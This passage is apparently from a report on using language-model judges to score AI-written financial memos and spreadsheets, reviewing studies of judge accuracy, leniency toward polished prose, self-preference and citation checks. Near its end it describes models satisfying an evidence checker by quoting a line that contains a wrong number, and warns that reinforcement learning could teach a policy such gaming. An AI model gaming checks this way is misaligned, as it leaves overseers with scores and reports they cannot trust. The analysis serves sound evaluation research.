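Lau and colleagues point out that their judge agreed with the final labels more often than the two bankers agreed with each other. This comparison is biased in the judge's favor. The final label is the consensus after a third banker has settled disagreements, so it should contain fewer mistakes than either banker's own labels. Mistakes by either banker, however, lower their agreement with each other. Suppose each is right 92% of the time and their mistakes are independent. They will agree on 0.92² + 0.08², or about 85%, of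 criteria. A judge that is right 88% of the time would seem more accurate than the bankers, even though it makes 50% more mistakes than either one.

The last column of the table is a fairer comparison. Gandalf's 88.2% falls between the two bankers' results. This column could favour the bankers instead, because their labels helped form the consensus, but they didn't determine it completely. If all the percentages cover the same criteria, the final label must have differed from both bankers' labels on about 4% of the criteria, presumably because the third banker noticed something the other two had missed.

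The judge compares less well with bankers on BankerVerifierBench. Two bankers agreed on 92.1% of criteria, which implies that each was wrong about 4% of the time if their mistakes were independent and the senior reviewer was always right. Gandalf was wrong 9.2% of the time, or about 7.8% with GPT-5.4, which is still nearly twice the bankers' estimated rate. Bankers may share some mistakes, which would make their true error rate higher than 4%, but the judge is probably not yet as reliable as a careful banker.

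The two exercises used tasks from the same benchmark, yet agreement between bankers was 84.6% in one and 92.1% in the other. The standard "as good as a human" therefore depends on who does the grading, which tasks they grade and how carefully they grade them.

The judge also does worse on some kinds of criteria than its average suggests. In GAUGE, it matched the experts on 91.2% of the most mechanical checks, but on 85.0% of those on assumptions and 82.9% of those on valuation, the two areas an investment committee depends on most. In BankerToolBench, the judge was right on 91.5% of criteria for technical correctness and 84.4% of those for transparency and auditability.

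With a long rubric, a judge's random mistakes affect the score much less than a consistent bias does, because random mistakes partly cancel out. At an error rate of 9.2%, a judge will get about nine verdicts wrong on a rubric with 100 equally weighted criteria. If the errors are random and fall in both directions, they will typically move the score by about 3 points. If they all fall in the same direction, they will move it by about 9, which is more than the 5 points between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on BankerToolBench.

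### What the rubric adds to the judge

In all these comparisons, the judge had an expert rubric. Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues (2026) tested a judge with and without one in *FrontierFinance*. Their benchmark, which is not Samaya's, has 25 tasks that each involve building a financial model from scratch, such as one for a buyout of the games company Electronic Arts. On the ten tasks where the researchers measured human performance, experts needed 18 hours on average. Other experts then graded the results, including attempts by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The grading took about two and a half hours per task.

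The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, with tools for reading spreadsheets and company filings. Its scores had a correlation of 0.20 with the experts' scores when it had only a rough guide to scoring from 0 to 100, and 0.62 when it received the expert rubric one category at a time.

The increase is large but based on little data. If it was measured on the 20 AI-built models that experts graded, the 95% interval around 0.62 runs from about 0.24 to 0.83. Someone without financial expertise wrote the rough guide, so a few paragraphs from a banker might have produced part of the same increase. The experts also graded with the rubric, so a judge without it may partly have been measuring something else. The result is good evidence that a judge must be told what the experts are looking for, but weaker evidence that this takes 140 criteria.

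A correlation also doesn't show whether the judge's scores are higher or lower than the experts' overall. Even with the rubric, the judge consistently rated the AI-built models higher than the experts did. It also seemed to favour its own work, so Krumdick and colleagues left Sonnet 4.6 out of part of their analysis.

### How judge errors distort strict pass rates

A small error rate can have a large effect when a benchmark requires everything to be right. Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) allow for this in MBABench-2.0, a set of 101 spreadsheet tasks presented in *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*. The tasks share one list of 129 criteria, of which 105 to 126 apply to each task. Fixed rules check 20 of the criteria, including whether the final figures are correct. An agentic judge using GPT-5.6 Sol checks the other 109, such as whether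 row labels are clear.

To pass, a workbook must get all the final figures right and break no more than a set number of criteria at each level of importance. Poeltl and colleagues added this tolerance because the judge sometimes flags a criterion that the workbook satisfies. Without it, a judge that wrongly flagged 2% of satisfied criteria would pass a flawless workbook only 11% of the time, if it checked all 109 criteria and its mistakes were independent. Even with the tolerance, the best agent passed 16% of the tasks.

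A shared list also lets the researchers test the judge on each criterion separately. If the judge often misjudges whether labels are clear, they can rewrite that criterion once for all tasks. Each task in BankerToolBench has its own criteria, so a criterion that the judge misjudges may appear in only one task.

BankerToolBench's test of whether work meets every critical criterion has no such tolerance, and GPT-5.4 passed it on 2% of tasks. On BankerVerifierBench, the same kind of judge wrongly rejected 6.8% of the criteria that the work had met. If that rate applies to critical criteria and a rubric has 20 of them, the judge has only about a 24% chance of passing work that meets all 20. The true share could therefore be nearer 8% than 2%, before allowing for failures that the judge misses. That is still very low, but the judge's errors affect the pass rate as well as the model's.

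### From criteria to an overall verdict

Bankers agree much less about whether a piece of work is good than about whether it meets a criterion. The 21 bankers rated how ready BankerToolBench's AI-generated work was to send, decided whether they would start again from scratch, and estimated the risk of a bad outcome if they sent it as it was. When one banker chose one of the better ratings, a second banker gave the same rating well under half the time. Rubrics are reliable because their criteria are narrower, but they don't make overall quality easier to judge.

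Lau and colleagues' blind comparison of two strong models also asked about formatting and accuracy, and a second one set GPT-5.4 against the much weaker Grok 4. The table shows how often the bankers' preference matched the higher rubric score, leaving out ties:

| Models compared | Formatting | Accuracy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and Grok 4 (48 comparisons) | 100% | 97.7% | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 (30 comparisons) | 51.7% | 82.6% | 75.9% |

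GPT-5.4 outscored Grok 4 by about 27 points on the full benchmark, so the first row shows that the rubric can distinguish strong work from weak. The second row is more relevant to training, because GRPO compares attempts by the same policy, which are often of similar quality. In that row, the rubric's result differed from the banker's judgment in 7 of 29 cases, about a quarter. With so few cases, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 88%.

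Some of those disagreements probably arose because bankers forgot to check formulas. The result for formatting is close to chance, partly because presentation was deliberately given little weight. "The model with the higher overall score" could mean either the better-scoring file on each task or GPT-5.4 every time. If it means GPT-5.4, the figures show that bankers usually preferred its work, but they are weaker evidence that the rubric can rank individual attempts.

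None of this directly tests a senior banker's verdict. The raters judging readiness were mostly predicting what a senior colleague would accept, and such colleagues probably review the raters' own work.

Krumdick and colleagues' experts used the rubric to grade each financial model across ten tasks. Their reviews of the same models also showed whether each would be quicker to fix or to rebuild.

| Who built the model | Average rubric score | Models to rebuild, out of 10 |
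|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 77.2% | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.9% | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.8% | 6 |

The rubric deducts more points for mistakes that take more work to correct, and it ranks the models in the same order as the number of rebuilds they needed. But Claude Opus 4.6 scored only nine points lower than GPT-5.4 while needing three times as many rebuilds. The experts would have thrown away most of the work, even though the average score of 61.8% suggests it was more than half finished. A more accurate judge would not bring the scores closer to the share of usable work, because the experts themselves gave those scores.

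## Judge leniency toward polished and authoritative prose

A lenient judge credits work that qualified practitioners would not. Leniency is uniform if it raises every memo's score by about the same amount, and selective if it mainly helps memos with certain features, such as neat formatting, confident wording or many references. Both kinds inflate a benchmark's scores and pass rates, but selective leniency can also change which memo scores highest, so it does more harm in training.

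### Why uniform leniency cancels out in GRPO

If the judge adds a constant *c* to every reward in a GRPO group, the group's mean also rises by *c* and its standard deviation stays the same, so the advantage doesn't change:

((Rᵢ + c) − (mean + c)) / standard deviation = (Rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation = Aᵢ

A judge that works through a rubric will rarely add exactly the same amount to every score. Suppose it wrongly credits a share *q* of the unmet criteria in every memo. A memo that deserves a score of *S* then gets *S* + *q*(1 − *S*) on average, so weaker memos gain more because they have more unmet criteria. This multiplies every gap between memos' scores by 1 − *q*, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels that factor. Dr. GRPO skips that division, so its training signal is weaker but points in the same direction.

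The exception is the maximum score. The table shows two kinds of leniency for the earlier group of four Norvane memos. In one, the judge adds 0.25 to every score, with scores capped at 1. In the other, it adds 0.20 only to memo B because memo B reads well.

| Memo | Correct score | Correct advantage | Advantage with 0.25 added to all | Advantage with 0.20 added to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.775 | +0.50 | +0.90 | +0.17 |
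| B | 0.625 | −0.50 | −0.30 | +0.50 |
| C | 0.50 | −1.32 | −1.51 | −1.66 |
| D | 0.90 | +1.32 | +0.90 | +0.99 |

In the fourth column, memos A and D both reach 1, so training no longer favours the better one. If every memo reached 1, the policy would learn nothing from the group. In the last column, training reinforces memo B more strongly than memo A, even though memo B still gives the wrong leverage.

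### Judges and payment experts

*Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) compared language-model judges with 26 experts from the payments industry. Five models each wrote a set of short explanations of why some types of merchant, from grocery stores to casinos, carry more risk than others. The same models then scored all five sets out of 10 for qualities such as accuracy and completeness. The experts scored them using the same rubric, without knowing which model had written which set. On average, the models' scores were 0.46 points higher than the experts'.

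The gap was not the same for every judge. Subtracting each model's reported self-bias from the score it gave itself shows what the other four models thought of its work:

| Author of the explanations | Experts | Other four models | The author itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 8.88 | 9.39 | 9.08 |
| GPT-5.1 | 8.81 | 9.13 | 8.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.20 | 8.57 | 9.34 |
| Grok 4 | 8.05 | 8.37 | 9.08 |
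| Perplexity Sonar | 7.73 | 8.31 | 8.52 |

When models scored one another's work, they gave 0.3 to 0.6 points more than the experts but ranked the five sets in the same order, so their leniency was nearly uniform. Leniency varied more when models scored their own work. GPT-5.1 gave itself almost exactly the experts' score, while Gemini 2.5 Pro exceeded theirs by 1.14 points. Hiding the authors' names reduced self-bias, measured relative to the other judges, by about a quarter on average.

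Self-preference is mainly a problem for benchmarks that compare models from different developers. In GRPO, one policy writes every memo in the group, so a judge biased toward that policy's style will tend to raise all their scores together.

The study has only five sets of explanations, which differed in content as well as style, so it can't show which qualities the judges scored generously. The experts aren't a perfect standard either. They ranked GPT-5.1 second, but its risk levels came fourth of the five when Wang and colleagues compared them with four years of payment data.

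Two judges can also largely agree on which work is better even though one gives lower scores. In *FinReasoning*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B to judge financial analyses by 19 models, partly on a rubric of 12 analytical skills. The two judges' scores correlated at 0.94, but one judge was systematically stricter. The researchers therefore use the scores to rank models, not to measure absolute quality.

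That precaution is sensible, but it addresses only uniform leniency. A correlation of 0.94 would be just as likely if both judges overrated the same polished style. Part of the rubric also rewards a clear framework and logical hierarchy, so some credit for presentation is intended.

### Seventeen banking presentations

*Better Deck or Different Judge?* (Gibert, Despujols and Rochet, 2026) examines this problem in the development of a system that writes presentations for corporate and investment banks. The system combines a 27-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.8-27B, with financial calculations, text templates and checks. Over eight rounds, Claude Opus scored 17 presentations, each out of 100, and listed their defects, which coding agents then tried to fix. Opus therefore both gave the advice and served as the main measure of whether it had worked.

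To check whether the presentations had really improved, Gibert and colleagues had eight judges from six model families grade the first and seventh rounds. All eight scored the later versions higher, by 5.6 to 13.9 points. Judges from the five families that hadn't guided the changes recorded gains of 7 to 14 points, so the improvement wasn't limited to qualities that Opus rewards. The models may still share some preferences that bankers don't.

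The level of the scores depended heavily on the judge. The same seventh-round presentations averaged 75.5 with Claude Sonnet and 93.4 with Qwen3.8-27B. The three most lenient judges rated nine or ten of the 17 presentations fit to send to a client unchanged, while Opus, Sonnet and GPT-6 Luna Pro rated none fit to send.

| Source of the variation in scores | Round 1 | Round 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between presentations | 59% | 14% |
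| Differences in the judges' overall leniency | 23% | 59% |
| Judges' reactions to particular presentations, and random error | 18% | 27% |

If one judge scores a whole group, GRPO removes the variation in the second row. In round 7, that leaves 41% of the variation. Only about a third of this remainder reflects differences that the judges agree on, and the rest is one judge's taste or chance. As a policy improves and its memos become more alike, selective leniency and noise could determine more of the reward. The comparison with GRPO is imperfect because these presentations were for 17 different tasks, whereas a GRPO group answers a single prompt.

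Leniency also varied between grading sessions. When Opus regraded the same seventh-round files, its average rose by 2.0 points, mostly because the credit presentations, which it graded in a single session, gained 5.6. If a developer splits one group of memos between a lenient session and a strict one, an otherwise uniform bias will favour some memos over others. Grading the group together avoids this, but may lead the judge to exaggerate the differences between them.

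In round 5, Sonnet scored the presentations 11.8 points higher than Opus did. Five days later, it scored the same files 13 points lower than it had before, just below Opus. The cause is unclear, but the settings, the tools or the model version may have changed. Anyone who had switched the judge from Opus to Sonnet on the first day could have mistaken the 11.8-point difference for the largest improvement in the project.

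Gibert and colleagues also removed the slides and template markers and had five judges compare the text alone. The judges scored the full system's text 20.4 to 33.6 points higher (out of 95) than text that the same 27-billion-parameter model wrote directly from a short prompt, so attractive slides can't explain the whole advantage. But the system's text was also longer, with a median of 4,996 words against 2,061, and differed in wording and structure. No bankers rated the presentations, so we don't know how much of the advantage they would recognise.

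### Tests of citations, confidence, formatting and length

Several 2026 studies change style more deliberately. They use general questions, not investment memos.

In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave judges pairs of answers to factual and mathematical questions, one correct and one wrong. In three tests of 500 pairs each, a language model added a persuasive feature to the wrong answer and made the correct one plainer or more hesitant. The table shows how often the judges still chose the correct answer.

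| Judge | Invented citations and institutions | Confident wording | Professional formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 99.0% | 97.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 92.4% | 95.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 92.8% | 91.2% |

Citations impaired judging much more than confident wording did, although both tests used the same set of questions about common misconceptions. This is probably because a citation looks like evidence, while a phrase like "it is definitively established" adds none. Confident wording may matter more in investment recommendations, which have no answer key.

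An earlier generation of judges had different weaknesses. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (2026), Zhou, Huang and colleagues took pairs of answers that people had already compared. They rewrote the worse answer to add a feature and the better one to remove it, then counted how many of a judge's correct choices became wrong. The ranges below cover the four strongest general-purpose models they tested: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini and Kimi K2.

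| Feature added to the worse answer | Correct choices that became wrong |
|---|---|
| Greater length | 11% to 31% |
| Attractive formatting | 12% to 22% |
| Assertive wording | 6% to 12% |
| Citations and references | 3% to 11% |

These figures include some noise. Across all 12 biases in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 correct choices to wrong ones and 291 wrong choices to correct ones, so its overall accuracy fell by only about two percentage points.

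Formatting mattered more in the Zhou study than in the Yin study, possibly because Zhou and colleagues used open-ended requests, which give a judge less to check than the mathematical problems Yin and colleagues used, which it can solve itself. If that explanation is right, style should have little influence on how a judge scores a criterion such as "states net debt to EBITDA as 2.5x" and more on how it scores "explains the company's competitive position convincingly".

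Both studies also exaggerate the contrast by improving the style of one answer and weakening the other. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, instead scored answers one at a time from 1 to 10 and kept their content fixed. Across seven older judges, cues expected to make an answer look better raised scores by only 0.02 to 0.24 points on average. With Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weaker judges, adding citations made almost no difference, but adding a sentence that described the answer as "carefully revised and professionally refined" raised scores by about 0.8 points.

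Unfavourable cues, such as a note that most reviewers disliked the answer, lowered scores by 0.36 to 0.94 points. This is substantial evidence against a general bias toward flattering prose. Training usually scores answers separately, as Xu and colleagues did, but even a small bonus for such prose could matter under GRPO when memos are otherwise nearly equal.

### A test for financial reports

None of the finance studies above changes only the polish of a report while keeping its content fixed. A study could do so in four steps:

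1. Bankers grade a set of plain memos against rubrics. Some of the memos contain planted errors, such as leverage of 2.0x for Norvane.
2. Editors write two new versions of each memo, one polished and one as plain as the original. Both keep the same figures, claims, sources and length, and someone else checks that they do.
3. The judge grades every version separately, several times and in random order.
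4. Bankers who haven't seen the originals grade the new versions too.

The effect of interest is the judge's bonus for polish minus the bankers' own bonus:

selective leniency = (judge's polished score − judge's plain score) − (bankers' polished score − bankers' plain score)

The second bracket matters because bankers may also score a memo higher when it reads well. The plain rewrite shows how much any change of wording moves the score. Researchers should analyse presentation criteria separately, because polish may deserve credit there.

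The study wouldn't need to be very large. When Opus graded the same presentation twice, the difference between its scores had a standard deviation of about 4 points. If memo scores vary by a similar amount and the errors are independent, 100 memos would give a standard error of about 0.4 points for the average difference between a judge's polished and plain scores. The planted errors would also show how often a polished memo with the wrong leverage scores higher than a plain one with the right leverage.

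### Strict judges

Some judges are no more lenient than people, and others are stricter. Gandalf, BankerToolBench's judge, wrongly rejected almost as many criteria as it wrongly accepted. In 153 assessments during the development of the banking system, Opus did not rate any presentation as ready to send.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, gave ten models the correct answers to 600 very difficult questions and asked them whether Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses matched. On a subset where nearly all the judges agreed, GPT-5.5 erred only by rejecting correct responses, while Gemini 3.7 Flash erred only by accepting incorrect ones. Gemini 3.7 Flash's leniency may partly reflect a preference for the responses of a related model.

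In training, wrongly accepting a claim is usually more dangerous than wrongly rejecting one, because a policy rewarded for attractive but false claims can learn to make more of them. Strictness also causes problems, because a judge that rejects sound but unusual work will push the policy toward conventional memos.

### Remedies and their measured effects

More detailed instructions can make a judge stricter. Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared a short prompt with a long one that included classification rules, a step-by-step procedure and examples. Their measure of leniency, the share of a judge's mistakes that are wrongful acceptances, fell from 81.3% with the short prompt to 52.4% with the long one.

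The long prompt therefore made little practical difference. The judges were wrong on 21 of the 600 questions overall, or about 3.5%, and the prompt barely changed that rate. If the total stayed at 21, wrongful acceptances fell from about 17 to 11 while wrongful rejections rose from about 4 to 10. The researchers relied partly on the judges' consensus to decide which answers were correct, so the exact split between the two kinds of error is uncertain.

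Telling a judge to be strict may reduce its general leniency but not its leniency toward style. When Xu and colleagues did this, the average score fell from about 8.5 to 5.5, but the judges reacted to style cues in much the same way. A specific warning worked better in the test with invented authorities, raising Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy from 78.8% to 90.6%. Asking the model to review its own verdict for bias raised accuracy only to 84.4%. In many of the remaining failures, the model identified the citation as invented but still judged its first verdict unbiased.

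A judge can do well on that test by distrusting citations, because only the wrong answers had citations added. In a memo, a real reference to a filing is useful and often required, so a judge that discounts all citations would penalise good work. The warning would need to specify that a reference earns credit only if the judge has found support for the claim in the source.

Some judges, including GAUGE's, already have to give evidence. The banking judges had to quote the presentations with page numbers, but their average scores still differed by 18 points. Neither study compared results with and without this requirement, so its effect on leniency is unknown.

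The effect of GAUGE's rule of resolving ties downward is also unmeasured. It is probably small, because five votes on three possible scores tie only when they split two-two-one. The rule does not apply when polish has swayed most of the votes.

More evidence supports using judges from several developers. The payment study didn't test panels directly, but the average of the other four models matched the experts' ranking even though some models greatly overrated themselves. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that averaging three models reduced the average deviation from human ratings by 35% for toxicity and 37% for sentiment.

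For the banking presentations, Gibert and colleagues estimated that averaging five judges' scores instead of using one judge would raise the reliability of the ranking from about 0.34 to 0.72. The reliability of the absolute scores would rise only to 0.45.

The remaining option is to calibrate the judge on examples that experts have marked. The long prompts in the Vaugrante study included examples with human ratings, and the average bias in toxicity scores fell from 0.21 to 0.12 points on a seven-point scale. The raters were members of the public, and the prompts also contained more instructions, so this is only indirect evidence for finance.

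A calibration that subtracts 0.46 points from every payment score would bring the average into line with the experts' but leave GRPO's advantages unchanged. To reduce selective leniency, a developer would need expert marks for both plain and polished work and an estimate of how the judge's excess score changes with length, citations and formatting. Sonnet's 13-point change within five days is a reason to repeat the calibration check whenever the model or its settings change.

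## Checking figures, calculations and filing citations

A careful judge that reads only the memo, without opening any filings, can catch numbers that contradict one another. For example, *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI-written report that assumed revenue growth of 8% a year, although its own table had revenue rising from $128.7 billion to $250 billion in seven years, which is nearly 10% a year.

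The same judge can't determine whether numbers that agree with each other are correct. Suppose memo B gives Norvane net debt of €250 million, EBITDA of €125 million and leverage of 2.0x. The division is correct and the result is plausible, so the judge can't detect from the memo alone that EBITDA in the accounts is €100 million. If the rubric lists 2.5x as the expected leverage, the judge can catch this error. But the Norvane rubric gives expected values for only a couple of figures, and a memo may contain dozens.

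### Four kinds of error

Memo B could have gone wrong in several ways, and each needs a different check:

| Error | What happened in memo B | Check that would find it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | The writer misread EBITDA as €125 million | Compare the figure with the accounts |
| Right value, wrong company, period or definition | The writer took €125 million from the company's adjusted EBITDA, which leaves out restructuring costs, and called it EBITDA | Compare what the figure refers to, as well as its digits |
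| Wrong arithmetic | The writer had €250 million and €100 million but divided them incorrectly | Recalculate |
| Unsupported citation | The memo cites a page that gives neither debt nor earnings | Read the cited page |

A citation can fail even if the figure is right, and a figure can be wrong even if the cited page contains it.

### Right number, wrong account

In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, how many shares the investment group Point72 held in the games company Take-Two at the end of 2022. The model answered 256, which appears in a filing but is the holding of only one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645 shares.

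NumTrace has 540 questions about documents filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC): 120 on company accounts, 220 on the holdings that large investment managers report each quarter on Form 13F, and 200 on executives' deferred pay. The researchers froze a set of 2,163 documents so that later amendments couldn't change the answers. They wrote software rules that extract each reference answer and record its entity, concept, period, unit and scope (for example, whether a holding belongs to one firm or a group).

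Three AI agents answered the questions, based on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Each agent searched the frozen documents, copied out the lines it needed, chose any formulas and wrote a short report with citations. Software then gave each number three verdicts:

- **Value** passes if the digits match the cited source and any arithmetic is correct. It ignores scale, so "$0.54 million" passes when the filing says $542.
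- **Binding** passes if the number refers to what the report claims, with the same entity, concept, period, unit and scope.
- **Support** passes if the cited source is authoritative and current, and backs both the number and its meaning.

A "right number, wrong account" error is a claim that passes the value check and fails the binding check. If *Vᵢ* and *Bᵢ* are 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the error rate over *N* claims is

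error rate = Σ Vᵢ(1 − Bᵢ) / N

The 256 shares have V = 1 and B = 0, so they count as one error. The name doesn't fit every case, because the definition also covers correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs, where the result may not appear in any filing.

| Agent | Value passes | Binding passes | Support passes | Wrong-account errors, share of all scored claims | Wrong-account errors, share of failing claims |
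|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 92.4% | 6.2% | 81.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.8% | 94.7% | 93.2% | 5.3% | 77.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 95.2% | 84.6% | 78.1% | 14.9% | 67.5% |

The last column covers only claims that failed at least one check, so it doesn't mean that most of the agents' figures were wrong. Excluding cases where correct arithmetic produced the wrong answer lowers the range from 67.5–81.8% to 54–72%. The agents rarely miscopied a number, and their most common mistake was choosing the wrong concept.

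Questions about a group's combined holdings made up 11% of the total but produced 44% of the wrong-account errors, and they covered only nine groups. Investment memos take more of their figures from company accounts, where the error rate was 1.8% for Claude, 0.7% for GPT and 5.4% for DeepSeek. At Claude's rate, a memo with 50 such figures would contain about one error. Some of the errors may come from the search tool, since simple test queries found all the necessary evidence for only 57% of questions.

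Small errors of definition are easy to miss. When asked for ExxonMobil's debt due within a year, Claude gave $4,892 million, which included only the long-term debt falling due. The full figure, including bank loans, was $4,955 million. That is only 1.3% higher, so a criterion with a 5% tolerance would accept Claude's answer. At a company with large short-term loans, the same mistake could seriously understate the debt.

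When a rubric gives the expected value, a binding check mainly explains an error that the judge would have found anyway. Of the 374 wrong-account claims that had a reference value, comparison with that value would have rejected 337. The binding check adds more for figures that the rubric doesn't list, because a simple search for the number in the filing would accept many of these errors.

Software checks can also be wrong. While developing the scorer, Zhu and colleagues fixed 18 types of fault in it, which raised Claude's binding pass rate from 70.8% to 93.8% even though its answers had not changed. Training a model with the first version would have penalised many correct figures.

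A financial analyst later reviewed 360 claims scored by the finished version. The results were weighted to represent all claims. By this estimate, about 20% of the claims marked as binding failures were actually correct, and about 5% of the passes were wrong. Of the 31 reviewed claims that failed the value check, the analyst judged 26 correct, so copying errors were even rarer than the table suggests.

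### Checking claims against their citations

NumTrace needs a reference answer for each question, which an ordinary memo doesn't come with. Haque and colleagues, who work at JPMorganChase, instead checked the sources that the reports themselves cited. Four commercial research agents from 2025 wrote reports on 25 large US companies, following the format of professional reports from two research firms. The check had three steps:

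1. GPT-5 extracts the individual claims and their citations. Reports had about 19 to 30 claims on average, most of them numerical.
2. GPT-4.1 compares each claim with the text of the cited page. If software can't extract the text, GPT-4o looks for the source through a web search.
3. The verdicts are combined into three rates: supported claims, claims missing from the cited source, and claims that nobody can verify because the link is too general, changes over time or doesn't open.

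The table shows the rates for reports in the first firm's format. The last column is GPT-5's average rating of each agent's reports for coverage, coherence, assumptions and depth.

| Agent | Supported | Not in the cited source | Unverifiable | Quality rating out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 86.0% | 11.2% | 2.9% | 2.02 |
| Perplexity | 75.6% | 18.5% | 5.9% | 2.12 |
| Gemini | 69.6% | 17.3% | 13.1% | 2.31 |
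| Grok | 53.2% | 34.1% | 12.7% | 2.02 |

Gemini's reports had the highest quality rating, although three in ten of their claims had no confirmed support. OpenAI's reports had the best citations but tied for the lowest quality rating. This comparison covers only four agents, so it only illustrates how a reward based on the text alone could favour the less reliable agent.

Haque and colleagues call a claim a hallucination if its cited source doesn't contain it, but some of these claims are true. One report correctly said that Amazon had about 10.6 billion shares outstanding but cited an article that didn't mention the number. Another gave the wrong end date for a UK investigation into Amazon, although the cited page showed the right one. A committee would want both corrected, but only the wrong date could mislead it about the facts.

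The share of unverifiable claims also depends on the format. In the second firm's format, Gemini's share of supported claims fell to 45.0%, largely because 43.3% of its claims were unverifiable. Its share of claims missing from the cited source also fell, to 11.7%.

The researchers ran a similar check on the professionals' reports, which often lack citations, by having GPT-5.2 search the web for evidence. For the first firm, it found support for 75.9% of claims, classed 4.7% as errors and couldn't verify the rest. Most of the supposed errors that the researchers looked into came from rounding or conflicting sources. For example, a report said that Johnson & Johnson had bought Momenta for $6 billion, while the announcement put the value at $6.5 billion, a larger difference than the 1% the check allowed. These rates aren't comparable with the agents', because the checker could use any source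 it found.

### Requiring a quotation

Checking a citation this way still relies on a language model to decide whether the page supports the claim. *Show Your Work* (Nandula, 2026) presents Filing-Evidence, a benchmark that uses software for this decision instead. Its 1,000 questions cover 90 filings by 45 large US companies. For each question, a model receives three pages and returns a value, its scale, the page number and a word-for-word quotation containing the value. If the pages don't contain the answer, it should reply "not found".

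Software checks that the response has the right format, that the model saw the cited page, and that the quotation appears on that page and contains the value. It then scores the answer by comparing the value with the filing's inline XBRL data, the machine-readable tags that companies attach to their figures to record the concept, period and unit. Because the company's tags provide the correct answer, no analyst or judge is needed.

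Nandula tested ten small open models. The best, Qwen3.5-9B, answered 82.7% of the answerable questions correctly with valid evidence on its first attempt, and the worst scored 17.1%. Pooled accuracy was 79.2% for current figures in the main statements but only 46.0% for business segments and 41.4% for numbers in prose, both of which matter in an investment memo.

Depending on the model and settings, between 16 and 167 of every 1,000 responses gave a wrong value but passed every evidence check. On first attempts, 57% of these had the wrong scale or unit, and another 30% used a figure from the wrong column or period of the correct line. Asked for a nine-month figure from Bank of America, one model quoted the correct line but answered −2,874 instead of 3,145, which was in another column.

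Larger models would probably make fewer of these errors, but NumTrace found the same kinds of mistake. The study is a preprint by an independent researcher, who used an AI assistant for the quality review. Nandula suggests that a stronger check could also require the model to quote the column heading and the statement of units.

In a further experiment, a model whose response failed a check was told which check it had failed and tried again. Accuracy rose by up to 3.9 percentage points, but the number of wrong answers that passed never fell, and it rose significantly for four of the ten models. A model can satisfy the checker by finding a line that contains its wrong number. Reinforcement learning involves far more attempts, so a policy could well learn to do this routinely.

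### Adding the checks to the reward

The simplest option is to make each check an ordinary weighted criterion. Memo B then loses 10 of its 40 points for the wrong leverage figure, but it can regain nine by naming three risks.

A separate term can cover figures that the rubric doesn't list. Let *S* be the rubric score, *e* the share of the memo's checked figures that fail and *λ* the size of the penalty:

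R = S − λe

If four of memo B's 20 figures fail and λ is 0.5, its reward is 0.625 − 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.525. But adding 20 correct, unimportant figures would halve the penalty. A fixed penalty per error would prevent this but make it safer to leave figures out. In NumTrace, Claude and GPT declined to answer about 17% to 18% of the items requested and DeepSeek declined 3.3%, so omissions matter when comparing their accuracy. The rubric should therefore still require the figures the committee needs.

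The third option is a gate, a check whose failure limits the whole score. GAUGE, the valuation benchmark by Lu and colleagues, has eight:

| Fault in the workbook | Highest possible score |
|---|---|
| The forecast uses information from after the task's date | 35 |
| The balance sheet doesn't balance | 40 |
| The cash flow statement doesn't match the cash on the balance sheet | 45 |
| Typed-in numbers fill more than 10% of the forecast cells | 50 |
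| An assumption cites a cell that is missing or empty | 50 |
| The business segments don't add up to the company total | 55 |
| A circular calculation has no solution | 60 |
| The step from company value to share value is missing or wrong | 60 |

The final score is the lower of the average and the lowest cap among the gates that the workbook triggers:

final score = min(average score, lowest triggered cap)

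One workbook passed 96% of its checks, but its balance sheet failed to balance in all five forecast years. Its average score was 60, but the cap reduced it to 40.

Code alone triggers the gates, so persuasive writing doesn't affect them. Removing them changed the order of only 11 of 276 pairs of agents in GAUGE's rankings, but in ten of those pairs the agent that had triggered more gates moved ahead. Gates could matter more in training, which compares individual pieces of work instead of averages over many tasks.

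### Memo B with a cap of 0.40

Suppose the Norvane rubric has a gate that caps the score at 0.40 if the leverage figure contradicts the accounts. Memo B's score then falls from 0.625 to 0.40, while memo A keeps its 0.775. If software applies the gate, memo B scores 0.40 even with the lenient judge that earlier gave it a perfect score.

The table shows the effect in the earlier group of four memos, assuming that the other three give the right leverage:

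| Memo | Score without the gate | Advantage | Score with the gate | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.775 | +0.50 | 0.775 | +0.65 |
| B | 0.625 | −0.50 | 0.40 | −1.21 |
| C | 0.50 | −1.32 | 0.50 | −0.71 |
| D | 0.90 | +1.32 | 0.90 | +1.27 |

Training now discourages memo B most strongly. It also discourages memo C less than before, although memo C hasn't changed.

False alarms do more harm with a gate than with an ordinary criterion. If software wrongly flags 1% of correct figures and any flag triggers the cap, it will cap the scores of about 40% of flawless memos with 50 figures, assuming its mistakes are independent. Gates therefore suit a few essential figures that software can check reliably.

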